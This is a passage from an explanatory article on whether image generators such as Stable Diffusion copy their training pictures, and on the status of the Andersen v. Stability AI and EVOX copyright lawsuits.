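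With real pictures, $f$ is unknown because nobody can list every possible sofa. A generated sofa that matches a training picture down to the cushions is clearly a copy, but a patch of grass may match one in a training picture by chance. If the result on common parts carries over to large models, a DreamBooth picture of your dog on a generic beach is more likely to have copied the beach than the dog.

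### Where the lawsuits stand

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in the artists' case in October 2023. He told the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies" and to give supporting facts. They filed an amended complaint with seven more artists and another defendant, Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main copyright claims go ahead. The ruling did not endorse the collage theory, because a court must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Stability called the reproduction of training pictures a glitch, the artists called it part of the design, and Judge Orrick left the dispute to be tested later. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024), a law firm's summary, the claims could proceed for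 now even if the model contains the artists' works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

The case has no trial date. *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the summary judgment hearing, at which he could decide claims without a trial, to 29 September 2027. Copyright claims continue against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the evidence on copying will most likely enter the case through them.

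A ruling may not depend on whether Stable Diffusion generalises. One claim is that the companies copied the artists' pictures to train on them, and that claim could succeed even if the model never reproduced any of the pictures. Fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, could also decide the case regardless of what the model stores.

In a newer case, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 car photographs. Three of the companies asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).
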